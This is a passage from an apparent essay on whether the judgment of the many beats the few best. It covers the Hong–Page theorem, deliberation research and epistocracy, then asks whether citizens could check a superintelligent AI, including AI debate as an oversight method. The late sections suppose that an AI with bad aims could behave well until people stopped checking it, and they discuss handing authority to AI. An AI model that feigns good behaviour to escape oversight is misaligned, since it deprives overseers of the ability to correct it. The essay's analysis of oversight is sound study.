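Ann scores 75 on average over the four starting points, while Bob and Cat each score about 69. Two copies of Ann would still score 75, because both would get stuck at plan B. But Bob and Cat together score about 81, because Cat can get from A to B and Bob can get from B to C. Ann and Bob together always reach the best plan. Ann and Cat together score only 75, because neither can improve on plan B, even though Cat alone does as well as Bob.

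Hong and Page tested the idea with a computer simulation. They placed 2,000 solutions around a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had a list of three different step sizes, from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 1, 4, 11 looked one place ahead, then four, then eleven, moved whenever she found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps helped. There were 1,320 possible lists. Groups worked as a relay, with each member starting where the last one had stopped, until nobody could improve the result. Averaged over fifty trials, the scores were:

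| Group | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten members, steps up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Twenty members, steps up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Ten members, steps up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The best solvers did worse as a group because their lists were too similar. But the randomly chosen solvers were nearly as good individually. In one typical run, the best of the 1,320 solvers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, while a solution picked at random was worth about 50. The simulation therefore compares very good solvers with slightly better ones, whereas Aristotle compares unremarkable citizens with the few best.

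Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that:

1. No solver ever makes a solution worse, and a second attempt by the same solver adds nothing.
2. No solver always finds the best solution.
3. Wherever the search stops short of the best solution, some solver can improve on it.
4. One solver has a higher average score than any other.

They then draw solvers at random from a supply that never runs out, so the same solver can be drawn many times. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best solvers in a larger pool.

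### Landemore's case for including everyone

The political theorist Hélène Landemore built on this result in *Democratic Reason* (2013) to make a general defence of democracy, by which she means discussion among equals followed by a majority vote. She argues that a group's variety of ways of thinking matters more than its members' average ability. Nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking it will need. She concludes that the easiest way to get enough variety is to include everyone, and calls this "Numbers Trump Ability".

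In a 2013 article, Landemore recommends choosing representatives at random, because a whole nation cannot hold one discussion. Random selection preserves common ways of thinking better than rare ones. A random assembly of 300 has about a 95% chance of including someone with a way of thinking shared by one citizen in 100, but only about a 3% chance if it is shared by one in 10,000.

Landemore's point about uncertainty is a good argument against picking thirty wise citizens and keeping them in power, because a panel chosen for its knowledge of ships may be useless in a plague. But uncertainty is also a reason to want people who learn quickly, and it does not show that each additional citizen helps.

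In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore considers the objection that a complex world needs specialists, not amateurs. She answers that experts can advise the amateurs, and that variety itself makes a group competent. Equality by Lot (2021), a blog about choosing officials by lottery, points out that she gives only a paragraph to the point about advisers. The gap is significant because amateurs who rely on advisers have to choose them well, as Ober's citizens do.

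### Whether the assumptions carry the conclusion

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. She explains the proof with a die whose six faces represent six solvers, of whom number 1 is the best. Fifty throws produce a random group of fifty. More than 99.9% of the time, this group includes all six solvers, who by assumption can always find the best solution together. The best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws, however, will all be copies of number 1. By assumption she sometimes fails, and copies of her do no better than she does alone, so the random group outperforms them.

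The theorem therefore compares everyone with the best solver alone. It does not compare the top twenty applicants with twenty random ones, because real applicants are all different people. Romaniega adds that, under the same assumptions, a million Einsteins would achieve no more than one Einstein, although in reality they could divide up the work.

Thompson's claim that the theorem was false depends on ties between solutions. If two solutions are equally good and the solvers can only move from one to the other, the group never reaches the best solution. Page replied that his book rules this out by requiring that some solvers be able to find a better solution. Romaniega objects that the book does not state the condition in that form. The dispute affects the quality of the original proof but matters little for politics, since the authors could repair the theorem by assuming that no two solutions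 have the same value.

The charge of triviality is more serious. If the whole group always succeeds and the best individual sometimes fails, the group's better performance is hardly surprising. In a debate that Romaniega quotes, Landemore replies that the result changed how she thought about intelligence in groups, and that people call such theorems trivial only when they favour democracy. A simple result can still be useful, as the example of Ann, Bob and Cat shows. Romaniega says that without the best solver the other two could not outperform her, but by his own numbers they do. The example proves that complementary skills can beat individual ability, but not how often they do.

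Romaniega also proves a rival theorem, in which ability beats diversity. He allows disagreement and doesn't rely on copies of the same member. The varied group's members are slightly less reliable. The able group has less variety, but its members never make a solution worse, and one of them can still make progress wherever the group needs it. Romaniega says he doesn't think this theorem has social content either. His assumptions favour the able group much as Hong and Page's favoured the varied one, so the two theorems mainly show that the conclusion depends on what one assumes about people.

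The simulation is better evidence than the theorem because its groups contain no copies of the same solver. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But they noticed that the best solvers were merely lucky. On one circle of solutions, all nine of the best lists included steps of 4 and 12, but on the next two circles none of the nine best included either step. These solvers could not solve new problems of the same kind, as an expert should be able to.

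Grim and colleagues then made neighbouring solutions similar in value, so that a solver who did well on one circle tended to do well on others. Once the values changed gradually enough, groups of the best solvers did slightly better than random groups (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). Random groups regained the lead when solvers could take longer steps, which created more useful methods than the best group covered. This suggests that a city should rely more on its best people for familiar problems, such as maintaining a harbour, and more on a varied group for problems where past success is a poor guide.

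Grim and colleagues also tested Thompson's explanation that the random groups did well because they were random. She had built groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random group. But that measure counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different steps as possible, those groups beat the random ones. So the advantage did come from variety, provided the variety was relevant to the problem.

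The theorem also cannot apply to a choice between two options. It assumes that nobody always finds the right option and that someone can always improve on a wrong one. With only two options, these assumptions contradict each other, because anyone who can move from the wrong option to the right one will always end up right. An Athenian audit ended in a choice between acquittal and conviction, so the theorem cannot support the power that Aristotle most wanted to give the many. It better suits the earlier stage, when people are still thinking of possible policies.

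Opinion on the result remains divided. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) argues that Hong and Page's work suggests some undemocratic bodies would outperform democracy. A diverse council chosen from competent people is an obvious candidate, since the theorem assumes that every member is competent. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) replies that critics are wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. The evidence from the models supports including people who know different things, but not the general claim that diversity matters more than ability.

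### How discussion can mislead a majority

Hong and Page's solvers always recognise an improvement, but in most political discussions people have to weigh evidence for and against a proposal, and they choose which evidence to mention. Bauer and Haret (2026) model how this can go wrong in *You All Need to Hear This*. Each person first votes for the option they know more evidence for. People who disagree with the majority then reveal all the evidence for their own side, while those who agree stay silent because they see nothing to correct. Then everyone votes again.

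In their example, five items of evidence favor option A and four favor option B, so A is the better option. Three people know three items each. Two of them each know two items for A and one for B, so they vote for A. The third knows one item for A and two for B, so he votes for B and loses. He then reveals his two items for B, which are new to the others. Each of them now knows three items for B and two for A, so they switch. Everyone now agrees on B, so nobody has a reason to say more, and the discussion ends with the wrong answer. If no two people started with the same item, the group had all nine and would have chosen A after sharing everything.

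Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose that sixty of a hundred items favour A and forty favour B, and that each person has learned five at random. Each person is right about 69% of the time, so a very large group will almost certainly vote for A before any discussion, as Condorcet's theorem implies. But the minority is also so large that its members together know all forty items for B. When they reveal these, everyone knows forty items for B and at most five for A, so the whole group switches to B.

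Bauer and Haret prove that the outcome depends on how much people know before they talk. They consider odd numbers of items, to avoid ties. In the example with a hundred items:

| Items each person knows at first | Before discussion | After one round | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 39 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 41 to 63 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 69 or more | Right | Right | Right |

These results become nearly certain as the group grows. In the middle row, a few people know so much in favour of A that they still support it after hearing everything for B. They are now the minority, so they speak up and persuade the others to support A again. Bauer and Haret think the top row is probably the most realistic, since people rarely study an issue so thoroughly before forming an opinion.

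The group goes wrong because only the minority has a reason to speak. If both sides had to present their evidence, everyone would see sixty items for A and forty for B. Athenian courts came close to this by giving both litigants time to speak. In simulations, the group also did well when the evidence for A was slightly harder to find, because A's supporters then started as the minority and so had a reason to speak. The model leaves out lying and doubt, and the people in it never notice that they have heard from only one side. A sensible assembly might notice, but it would still need to ask the silent majority for its reasons.

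### What happens when real people talk

Experiments have found a similar failure with a different cause. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. When the psychologists divided his good points among the members, fewer than a quarter did, although each group still had all the information between them. Members mostly discussed the information they all had. This is a problem for Waldron's reading of Aristotle, in which citizens reach a better view by sharing what each of them alone knows.

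Discussion works much better when people can recognise the right answer once someone explains it. In one logic puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students solved a version of this puzzle alone, compared with about three-quarters of groups. One person who sees why 7 matters can convince the rest. Landemore uses this kind of result to defend the assumption that people recognise better solutions. That defence is fair for puzzles, but few political arguments are as conclusive.

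Discussion can also improve estimates. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then some discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers. The groups did not influence one another, so the crowd gained from discussion without everybody making the same mistake.

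Evidence on varied teams is more mixed. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Diversity and team performance* (2017), an informal review of the research, found no clear overall effect on performance, partly because people tend to divide into insiders and outsiders. In Good Authority's interview *Diversity isn't just about justice*, Page cites studies of millions of scientific papers and patents, in which varied teams produced the best work. Because scientists and inventors are already highly trained, these studies support mixing different kinds of experts more than they support replacing experts with ordinary citizens.

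Citizens' assemblies test the claims about ordinary people more directly. In 2004 British Columbia gathered 160 citizens, chosen almost entirely by lot, who studied voting systems for most of a year and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In 2017 the 99 randomly chosen members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended that the country allow abortion, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. These assemblies show that ordinary people can handle hard material and reach a decision, but not that their decisions were correct, since there is no agreed test of the right voting system or abortion law. The organisers also chose the experts and the timetable, which gave them some of the power that Ober's council has over the agenda.

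The way a group discusses an issue strongly affects whether its members' views become more extreme. In Colorado in 2005, researchers brought together small groups of people with similar politics to discuss climate change and other disputed issues. Liberal groups became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative. In a Finnish experiment published in 2015, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues gave like-minded groups trained moderators, balanced information and rules for discussion, and the groups did not become more extreme. Plato's fear of the crowd is therefore justified for some meetings, but discussion does not always have the effect he describes.

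### Errors that run in the same direction

Defenders of epistocracy accept that independent mistakes cancel out, but deny that voters' mistakes are independent. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this argument in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He considers a hopeful case in which 98% of voters know nothing and guess, so their votes split evenly and the informed 2% decide the result. If the uninformed instead lean slightly towards the wrong answer, by 52% to 48%, the right answer gets only about 49% of the vote, even with every informed voter supporting it. A larger electorate makes this defeat more certain, as the jury theorem implies whenever voters' average competence is below one half.

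Caplan supports his claim with a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 Americans and 250 economists the same questions. The public was more pessimistic than the economists, more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, and more inclined to judge the economy by jobs rather than output. Much of the gap remained after he adjusted for differences in income, job security and ideology. His explanation is that voters lose nothing by keeping comforting beliefs, because one vote almost never changes an election. Galton's competitors, by contrast, had a reason to be careful because they could win a prize.

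The survey is good evidence that the public's errors can be systematic, at least where economists agree for good reasons. It is weaker evidence for handing power to economists, who can also go wrong together, as with the 2007 panel. Caplan's argument also concerns voters who have not discussed the issue. In a 2003 experiment led by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of Americans spent a weekend discussing foreign policy. The share who knew that foreign aid is at most 1% of the federal budget rose from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds, and support for increasing aid rose from about a fifth to about half. A shared mistake can therefore become less common when people have time and good information, which most voters lack.

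Hong and Page's result doesn't refute Caplan's argument either. A post on Econlib, an economics website, praises Page for making individual competence one of his key conditions. Landemore replies to epistocrats that discussion filters out bad reasoning, so one more uninformed participant can at most delay the decision. This holds for solvers who always recognise an improvement, but not in Bauer and Haret's model, where true but one-sided evidence can turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

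The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that a defendant could rightly object if the jurors who convicted him had ignored the evidence, because they have power over his life. He thinks citizens have the same kind of claim against an incompetent electorate, because voters have power over everyone. He considers several remedies, including a test for voters, extra votes for people who pass it, and a council of knowledgeable citizens that could veto laws but not make them. The council would reverse Solon's arrangement, in which the many checked the few.

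### Choosing the knowledgeable

Defenders of democracy reply that knowledge does not remove bias. Dan Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of figures about either whether a skin cream worked or whether a gun ban had reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better with the skin cream. With the gun ban, they tended to use their skill only when the obvious reading went against their politics, so political opponents who were highly numerate disagreed more than those who were not. A later Swedish replication did not find that numeracy made the bias worse, so the result is uncertain. It is still a reason not to assume that people who pass a test of knowledge will also judge fairly.

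A test also gives power to whoever writes and marks it. Until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, officials in the American South used literacy tests, which they could pass or fail people on as they pleased, to keep Black citizens from voting. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, a reply to her critics, the philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the more basic objection that nobody has the right to choose which fellow citizens to exclude. Landemore adds that an epistocracy might work for a while but would eventually face a problem that only the excluded understood.

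David Estlund, another philosopher, raises a difficulty that would remain even with an honest test. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he considers John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Educated people may come disproportionately from one class or race, and may share prejudices that do more harm than their education does good. Perhaps nobody could identify these prejudices well enough to correct for them. The problem of correlated error would then apply to the few best as well.

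Brennan proposes that everyone vote, take a short quiz and report their age, income, race and so on. Statisticians would then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. This would keep the views of poor citizens in the result, but the people who chose the questions and the statistical model would have great influence, and few citizens could check their work.

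A simpler proposal would let everyone vote but give some votes more weight. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) describes a scheme in which participants write quiz questions about the issue, review one another's and answer a selection, and their scores determine the weights. If errors are independent and we know each person's competence *p*, the ideal weight is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so six of the weaker judges would have to agree to outvote the expert.

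Such weights would stop two weaker judges from outvoting an expert and making the group less accurate than he is alone. But Manfredi leaves out cheating, and a faction could write questions that favoured its own members. If the high scorers share a blind spot, giving their votes extra weight also makes the group more likely to share it.

### Knowing better and having a right to rule

A fair and reliable way to identify the people who know most might answer all these objections. Estlund argues that even then those people would not be entitled to rule. He thinks it is a fallacy to infer that someone who knows better should therefore be in charge. A doctor may know exactly what I should eat, but that does not give him the right to make me eat it. Estlund's example contradicts Plato's Stranger, who thought that a skilled physician needed no consent. It also counts against the premise of the *Republic*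 that those who have the relevant knowledge should direct the activity, which Aristotle does not challenge in his argument about the many.

Estlund thinks that authority over others needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the wise are, so no justification for rule by a particular group of them can meet this standard. Brennan answers that a majority also rules people who never agreed to obey it, and that an incompetent majority wrongs them. Estlund thinks equal voting needs less justification because it does not single out some citizens as fit to rule the others.

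This makes the argument about rights a strong reply to permanent rule by a class of experts, but competence still matters. Estlund himself points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a city could settle every question by tossing a coin. He therefore requires democracy to make better decisions than chance would. His defence still needs this weak version of Aristotle's claim, which doesn't require the many to judge better than the few best.

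## Whether the argument holds against a superior artificial intelligence

Plato's philosophers and Brennan's knowledgeable voters are human beings, so each is ignorant of something other people know. Several companies now hope to build artificial intelligence (AI) without that limitation. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced people in the industry that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human intelligence, is imminent. Aristotle's argument would be hardest to defend against a system that judged every part of every question better than any person did. Ordinary people might still be able to check such a system by rejecting its decisions or removing it, even if they had no claim to make the decisions themselves.

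### The case for handing decisions over

People who favour delegation argue that once statistics show self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, Mills explains, if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep those decisions for themselves. This argument is better than Plato's because anyone can compare accident figures, whereas Plato asked citizens to trust a knowledge of the good that they could not assess. A person who insists on making the worse decision may also harm others, as a bad driver does, so he cannot simply appeal to his own freedom.

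Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines a more general version, which he calls AI preemptionism: the view that a reliable system's verdict should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. The argument comes from work by Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski on human authorities. If an adviser reliably does better than you, mixing your opinion with his will usually make the result worse. Lange rejects this view, partly because people may assume that the system has already considered everything they know. He would have them defer by default, except when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system shows bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system probably missed.

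Humans also still oversee self-driving cars. Passengers choose the destination, crashes are easy to recognise, and a government can order a dangerous fleet off the road. The example therefore supports letting AI perform a task under supervision. It gives much less support to letting AI decide what a country's taxes should achieve, because people disagree about what would count as a failure.

### Variety, corruption and the user's knowledge

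Aristotle's audience can outdo a good critic because, for each part of the play, someone in the audience judges it better than he does. This reason would not apply to an AI that judged every part better than any spectator. Ober's reason for not handing the whole issue to one expert would not apply either, since the AI would be the best authority on both ships and Sparta. People might still know facts that the AI lacked, like the traders who had seen the mercenaries. That is a reason to consult the many but not to let them decide, because they could report those facts to the AI, as informants did to the Persian king, and it could then make better use of the facts than they could.

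The argument from corruption holds up better. An AI system avoids the faults Aristotle had in mind, since it has no use for a bribe and does not lose its temper, but a company may run a million copies of one system, and they all share its faults. In Aristotle's comparison, the copies are more like a small amount of water, which is easier to spoil than a large one. Someone who wanted to corrupt 501 jurors would have to win over most of them, whereas a single change in training could alter every copy. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that when a system's rules coerce its users, the people who chose the rules are the main coercers. Anyone who wanted to corrupt a government run by AI might need to reach only those people.

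Aristotle's point that users can judge results holds up best against a superior AI, because it doesn't require users to be cleverer than makers. Such a system might predict better than a patient how much an operation will hurt, just as Plato's cook predicts better than the guests how much they will enjoy a meal. But we still need the patient's report to find out whether the prediction was right. This gives people a reason to keep a check on a system that plans better than they do.

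The knowledge of the many is useful only if they can connect what happens to them with what the AI system did. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If that happened, a person could still tell that he had lost his savings, but not whether the system had caused the loss or prevented a bigger one.

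### How many people should outweigh a better judge

The ideal voting weight introduced earlier, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), gives the number of people with independent errors needed to outweigh a superior system. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived the weight in 1982, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies how reliable the resulting decisions are.

Suppose a system that is right 99% of the time recommends a policy. Before anyone else judges it, the odds are 99 to 1 that the policy is right. Someone who is right 60% of the time is 1.5 times as likely to object to a wrong policy as to a right one (0.6 divided by 0.4), so each objection multiplies the odds against the policy by 1.5, and each vote in favour cancels one objection. If there are eleven more objections than votes in favour, the odds against the policy are multiplied by about 86, which is not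 enough to overcome 99. A margin of twelve multiplies them by about 130, so the people should prevail. Dividing the logarithms of the odds gives the same threshold, since the system's weight is 4.60 and each person's is 0.41, and 4.60 divided by 0.41 is a little over eleven.

At a margin of twelve, the people are only slightly more likely to be right than the system, with a probability of about 57%. They would need a margin of 23 for that probability to reach 99%. List explains in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that a majority's reliability depends only on each voter's competence and the difference in votes between the two sides, not on the size of the crowd. A vote of 506 to 494 is therefore as reliable as a vote of twelve to none. But if 1,000 people really were right 60% of the time, their vote would almost never be that close, so such a result would be a reason to doubt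 their competence.

| Chance that the system is right | Margin needed if p = 0.6 | Margin needed if p = 0.51 | Can a crowd with a 90% ceiling prevail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 35 | Yes |
| 90% | 6 | 55 | No |
| 99% | 12 | 115 | No |
| 99.9% | 18 | 173 | No |
| 99.9999% | 35 | 346 | No |

The last row implies that a margin of 35 ordinary people should overrule a system that is wrong once in a million times. That is hard to believe, and the explanation lies in the assumptions:

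1. The question has two possible answers, which are equally likely before anyone judges.
2. Everyone's competence is known.
3. People's errors are independent of one another.
4. People's errors are also independent of the system's errors.
5. Approving a bad policy is no worse than rejecting a good one.

If people share errors that keep even a huge crowd from being right more than 90% of the time, the odds that its verdict is correct are at most 9 to 1, which gives it a weight of 2.20. A system that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60, so no majority, however large, should overrule it.

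The fourth assumption is just as doubtful, because the rare questions that a superior system gets wrong are probably hard for people too. Suppose people are right 60% of the time overall but only 40% of the time when the system is wrong. About 40% of them will then disagree with the system whether it is right or wrong, so their votes are almost useless for detecting its mistakes.

People also have to find out how reliable the system is. Berend and Kontorovich show that no single rule is best when competence has to be estimated from past answers. For judges with short records, they consider a more cautious weight, the estimated competence minus one half. A judge who seems to be right 99% of the time then gets 0.49 and an ordinary person who seems to be right 60% of the time gets 0.10, so five ordinary people can outvote the better judge. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than 1%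 of the time, people would have to check about 300 answers and find no mistakes, which they could do for medical diagnoses but hardly for new constitutions.

### Doubts about the system's aims

So far the system's errors have been failures of ability. Suppose instead that its ability is perfect, but people think there is a one-in-five chance that it opposes their aims and would deliberately recommend the wrong policy. For them, its recommendation is then only 80% likely to be right, or odds of 4 to 1, and a margin of four votes among independent people with *p* = 0.6 is enough to outweigh it.

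However intelligent a system is, doubt about its aims limits how far people should trust it, just as shared errors limit how far anyone should trust a crowd. If shared errors hold a large crowd to 90% accuracy, its judgment should still prevail over that of a perfectly able system that people trust only 80%. The many may therefore have a better claim to judge a superior system when they doubt its motives than when they doubt its competence.

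A rival AI system could also make ordinary people's judgment more useful. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives an example in which two leading judges each have a third of the total weight and three weaker judges have a ninth each. If the leading judges are right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the group is right about 93% of the time. The weaker judges decide the result whenever the leaders disagree, but have no effect otherwise. Two equally reliable AI systems that disagreed would likewise cancel each other out, and a margin of one person instead of twelve could settle the matter. This would work only if the systems did not make the same mistakes or cooperate to mislead people.

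### Raising an alarm without overruling

A crowd that should not overrule a system may still be good at noticing the system's mistakes. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations and ten are wrong. A crowd that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the system's, objects to nine of the ten bad recommendations, but also to 99 of the 990 good ones. If the crowd's vote were final, it would do great harm, because eleven of every twelve objections would be mistaken.

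But if each objection led only to a review, reviewers could find nine of the ten mistakes by examining 108 recommendations instead of 1,000. They would need a better method than the crowd's first impression, such as a longer trial or a rival system's analysis. A one-in-twelve chance of error doesn't justify refusing a medicine that has already passed its trials, but it may justify delaying a decision that nobody can reverse. The Athenians benefited in this way from the night's delay over Mytilene.

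This argument supports letting the many check the AI system, but not letting them rule. It requires them to disagree with the system for reasons of their own, but they don't have to know the right policy or even be right most of the times they object.

### When everyone asks the same system

Lange's track-record argument is strongest when one person decides alone. A person who is right 60% of the time should accept the verdict of a system that is right 99% of the time. But if 200 people do this before they vote, the vote just repeats the system's answer 200 times. If they had judged independently, they would have voted against the system by a margin of at least twelve about 98% of the times it was wrong. Deferring is sensible for each person, but when everyone does it, the group loses evidence that could have exposed a mistake.

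Even occasional copying can make a crowd repeat a leader's mistakes. In the earlier model of an opinion leader, the members of a large crowd copied him a quarter of the time and were right 60% of the time when they judged for themselves, yet the crowd almost always repeated his mistakes. If the leader is a system that is right 99% of the time, the crowd will be right 99% of the time too. That is slightly worse than if everyone had judged independently, and the crowd no longer catches the system's mistakes. Someone who looked only at the crowd's accuracy might not notice the loss, because 99% still seems very reliable.

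People may follow an AI's advice even when they have good reason not to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes people deferring to advice that was usually wrong. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who let AI form their opinions may reason less well for themselves, and recommends making AI help optional and having it offer several options rather than one. A simpler protection would be to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. They could still follow its advice afterwards, and the recorded judgments would show whether they had seen a problem independently.

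Consulting several AI systems helps only if their errors differ. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that shared training data or a common origin can affect how often models disagree. If their errors are correlated, the models will be unanimously wrong more often than if they were independent, and a user cannot tell a unanimous error from a unanimous correct answer. Disagreement can also mislead citizens, who would reject a very reliable panel if they treated every split as a failure. With twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time.

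### Whether such a system would be beyond comparison

The weights give one way to understand the person Aristotle describes as beyond comparison. As a judge's probability of being right approaches 100%, the weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) grows without limit. Any judge who sometimes errs has a finite weight, which enough independent people could in theory match, so only an infallible judge would be literally beyond comparison.

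Aristotle's exception also requires more than accurate judgment, since it describes a person who surpasses everyone else in excellence as well as political capacity. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever aim one happens to have. He considers cleverness admirable if the aim is good and villainy if it is bad, and holds that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good. A superintelligent system would certainly be clever, but whether it had practical wisdom would depend on its aims, which cannot be inferred from its success at mathematics or medicine.

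Nobody can yet assume that a superior AI's aims are good. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 from Britain's AI Security Institute to the prime minister. The institute says that no known method can ensure that an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. Even a method that worked would guarantee only obedience to the developers, who might have bad aims. Aristotle's exception therefore does not cover a system merely because it is more intelligent than everyone else.

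Aristotle's argument for audits would lose much of its force if a future system were good, and perhaps even free of the "bad element" he finds in every human being. But people would still need evidence of its goodness, and a system with bad aims would have a reason to behave well until they stopped checking it. Keeping a check on a good system would do some harm, because people would sometimes reject sound advice, and the harm may be serious if the advice concerns an epidemic. If the system turns out to be bad, however, people who have given up the power to remove it may have no way to correct the mistake.

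### Deference without conditions

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) consider replacing votes with an AI system that works out what a population wants. They think such systems can help people understand their disagreements but should not make binding decisions. Citizens can see how a vote counts each of them equally, but they cannot easily see how a complex model has weighed what they told it. They also cannot hold a language model morally responsible the way they can an official. An Athenian general who misbehaved could lose his property, citizenship or life, whereas removing an AI system may prevent further harm but does not punish it.

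Revel and Pénigaud also describe deference to a superintelligent adviser as a new form of epistocracy. Legitimate authority normally depends on conditions, such as winning the next election. But they ask who would be qualified to resist a judgment that people regard as superintelligent. Deference to such a judgment would become blind, and citizens would no longer see themselves as people whose claims count in their own right.

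This warning is convincing if citizens have to out-argue the system before they can reject its decisions, but they don't have to adopt that rule. Athenian jurors voted without stating their reasons, and voters today can remove a government because they distrust it. Citizens could keep the same power over a system that won every debate. But they might stop using it, because each time they used it, the best available adviser would tell them that they were making a mistake.

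Steingrüber and Baum are less sure that democracy has the better case. They ask whether experts or the people affected should choose the values that AI systems follow. The people affected may know best what is good for them, but supporters of democracy still have to show that letting them choose would make them better off, and to address cases where voters seem to act against their own interests. The jury theorem also applies to experts voting among themselves. And the theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which fits badly with the moral uncertainty that leads many people to favour a democratic choice.

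Steingrüber and Baum think a better argument may be that nobody should use AI to coerce others without justification. They imagine a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. It coerces nobody if its user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop himself, but it may coerce people if everyone has to use it. They suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and preventing any company from gaining a monopoly. People could leave a bad assistant if there were several to choose from, but they could not switch away from a single system that governed the whole country, so they would still need the power to remove it.

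### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued over these questions in public. Mills reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. She also cited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that people should have agency over the future.

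Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports him saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writings and the statements of other Anthropic leaders still suggest support for a handover.

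Amodei's distinction resembles Solon's, which let able men hold office while the people elected and audited them. But an AI given enough separate tasks can end up governing. If AI drafted the budget, predicted its effects and reported on how it had worked, citizens would keep all their formal powers but depend on the AI for nearly everything they knew when using them. To audit the AI, they would need some information from another source.

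Some people in the AI industry expect a handover of power to AI without wanting one. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an AI developer who saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence. He hoped it would be benevolent and thought this much better than everyone dying. That is a reason to prefer one disaster to another, but it doesn't show that the system would judge well or deserve to rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that most leaders of AI companies reject a handover but says they have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

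The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants people to be able to tell when a system is going wrong and step in, developers to report risks and incidents, and independent experts to check how developers manage those risks. These are mainly powers to check AI, and they do not require people to make every decision. They give much of the checking to experts, as Aristotle's imagined objector did when he said that physicians should answer to physicians. Ordinary citizens would have to rely on those experts to find faults they could not see themselves, and on elected governments to act on them.

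## Tests of pooled human judgment against AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure how well ordinary people can judge an AI that knows more than they do. Much of this work tests debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Like Ober's citizens, the judge hears from experts who have a reason to expose each other's mistakes.

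### Debates before human judges

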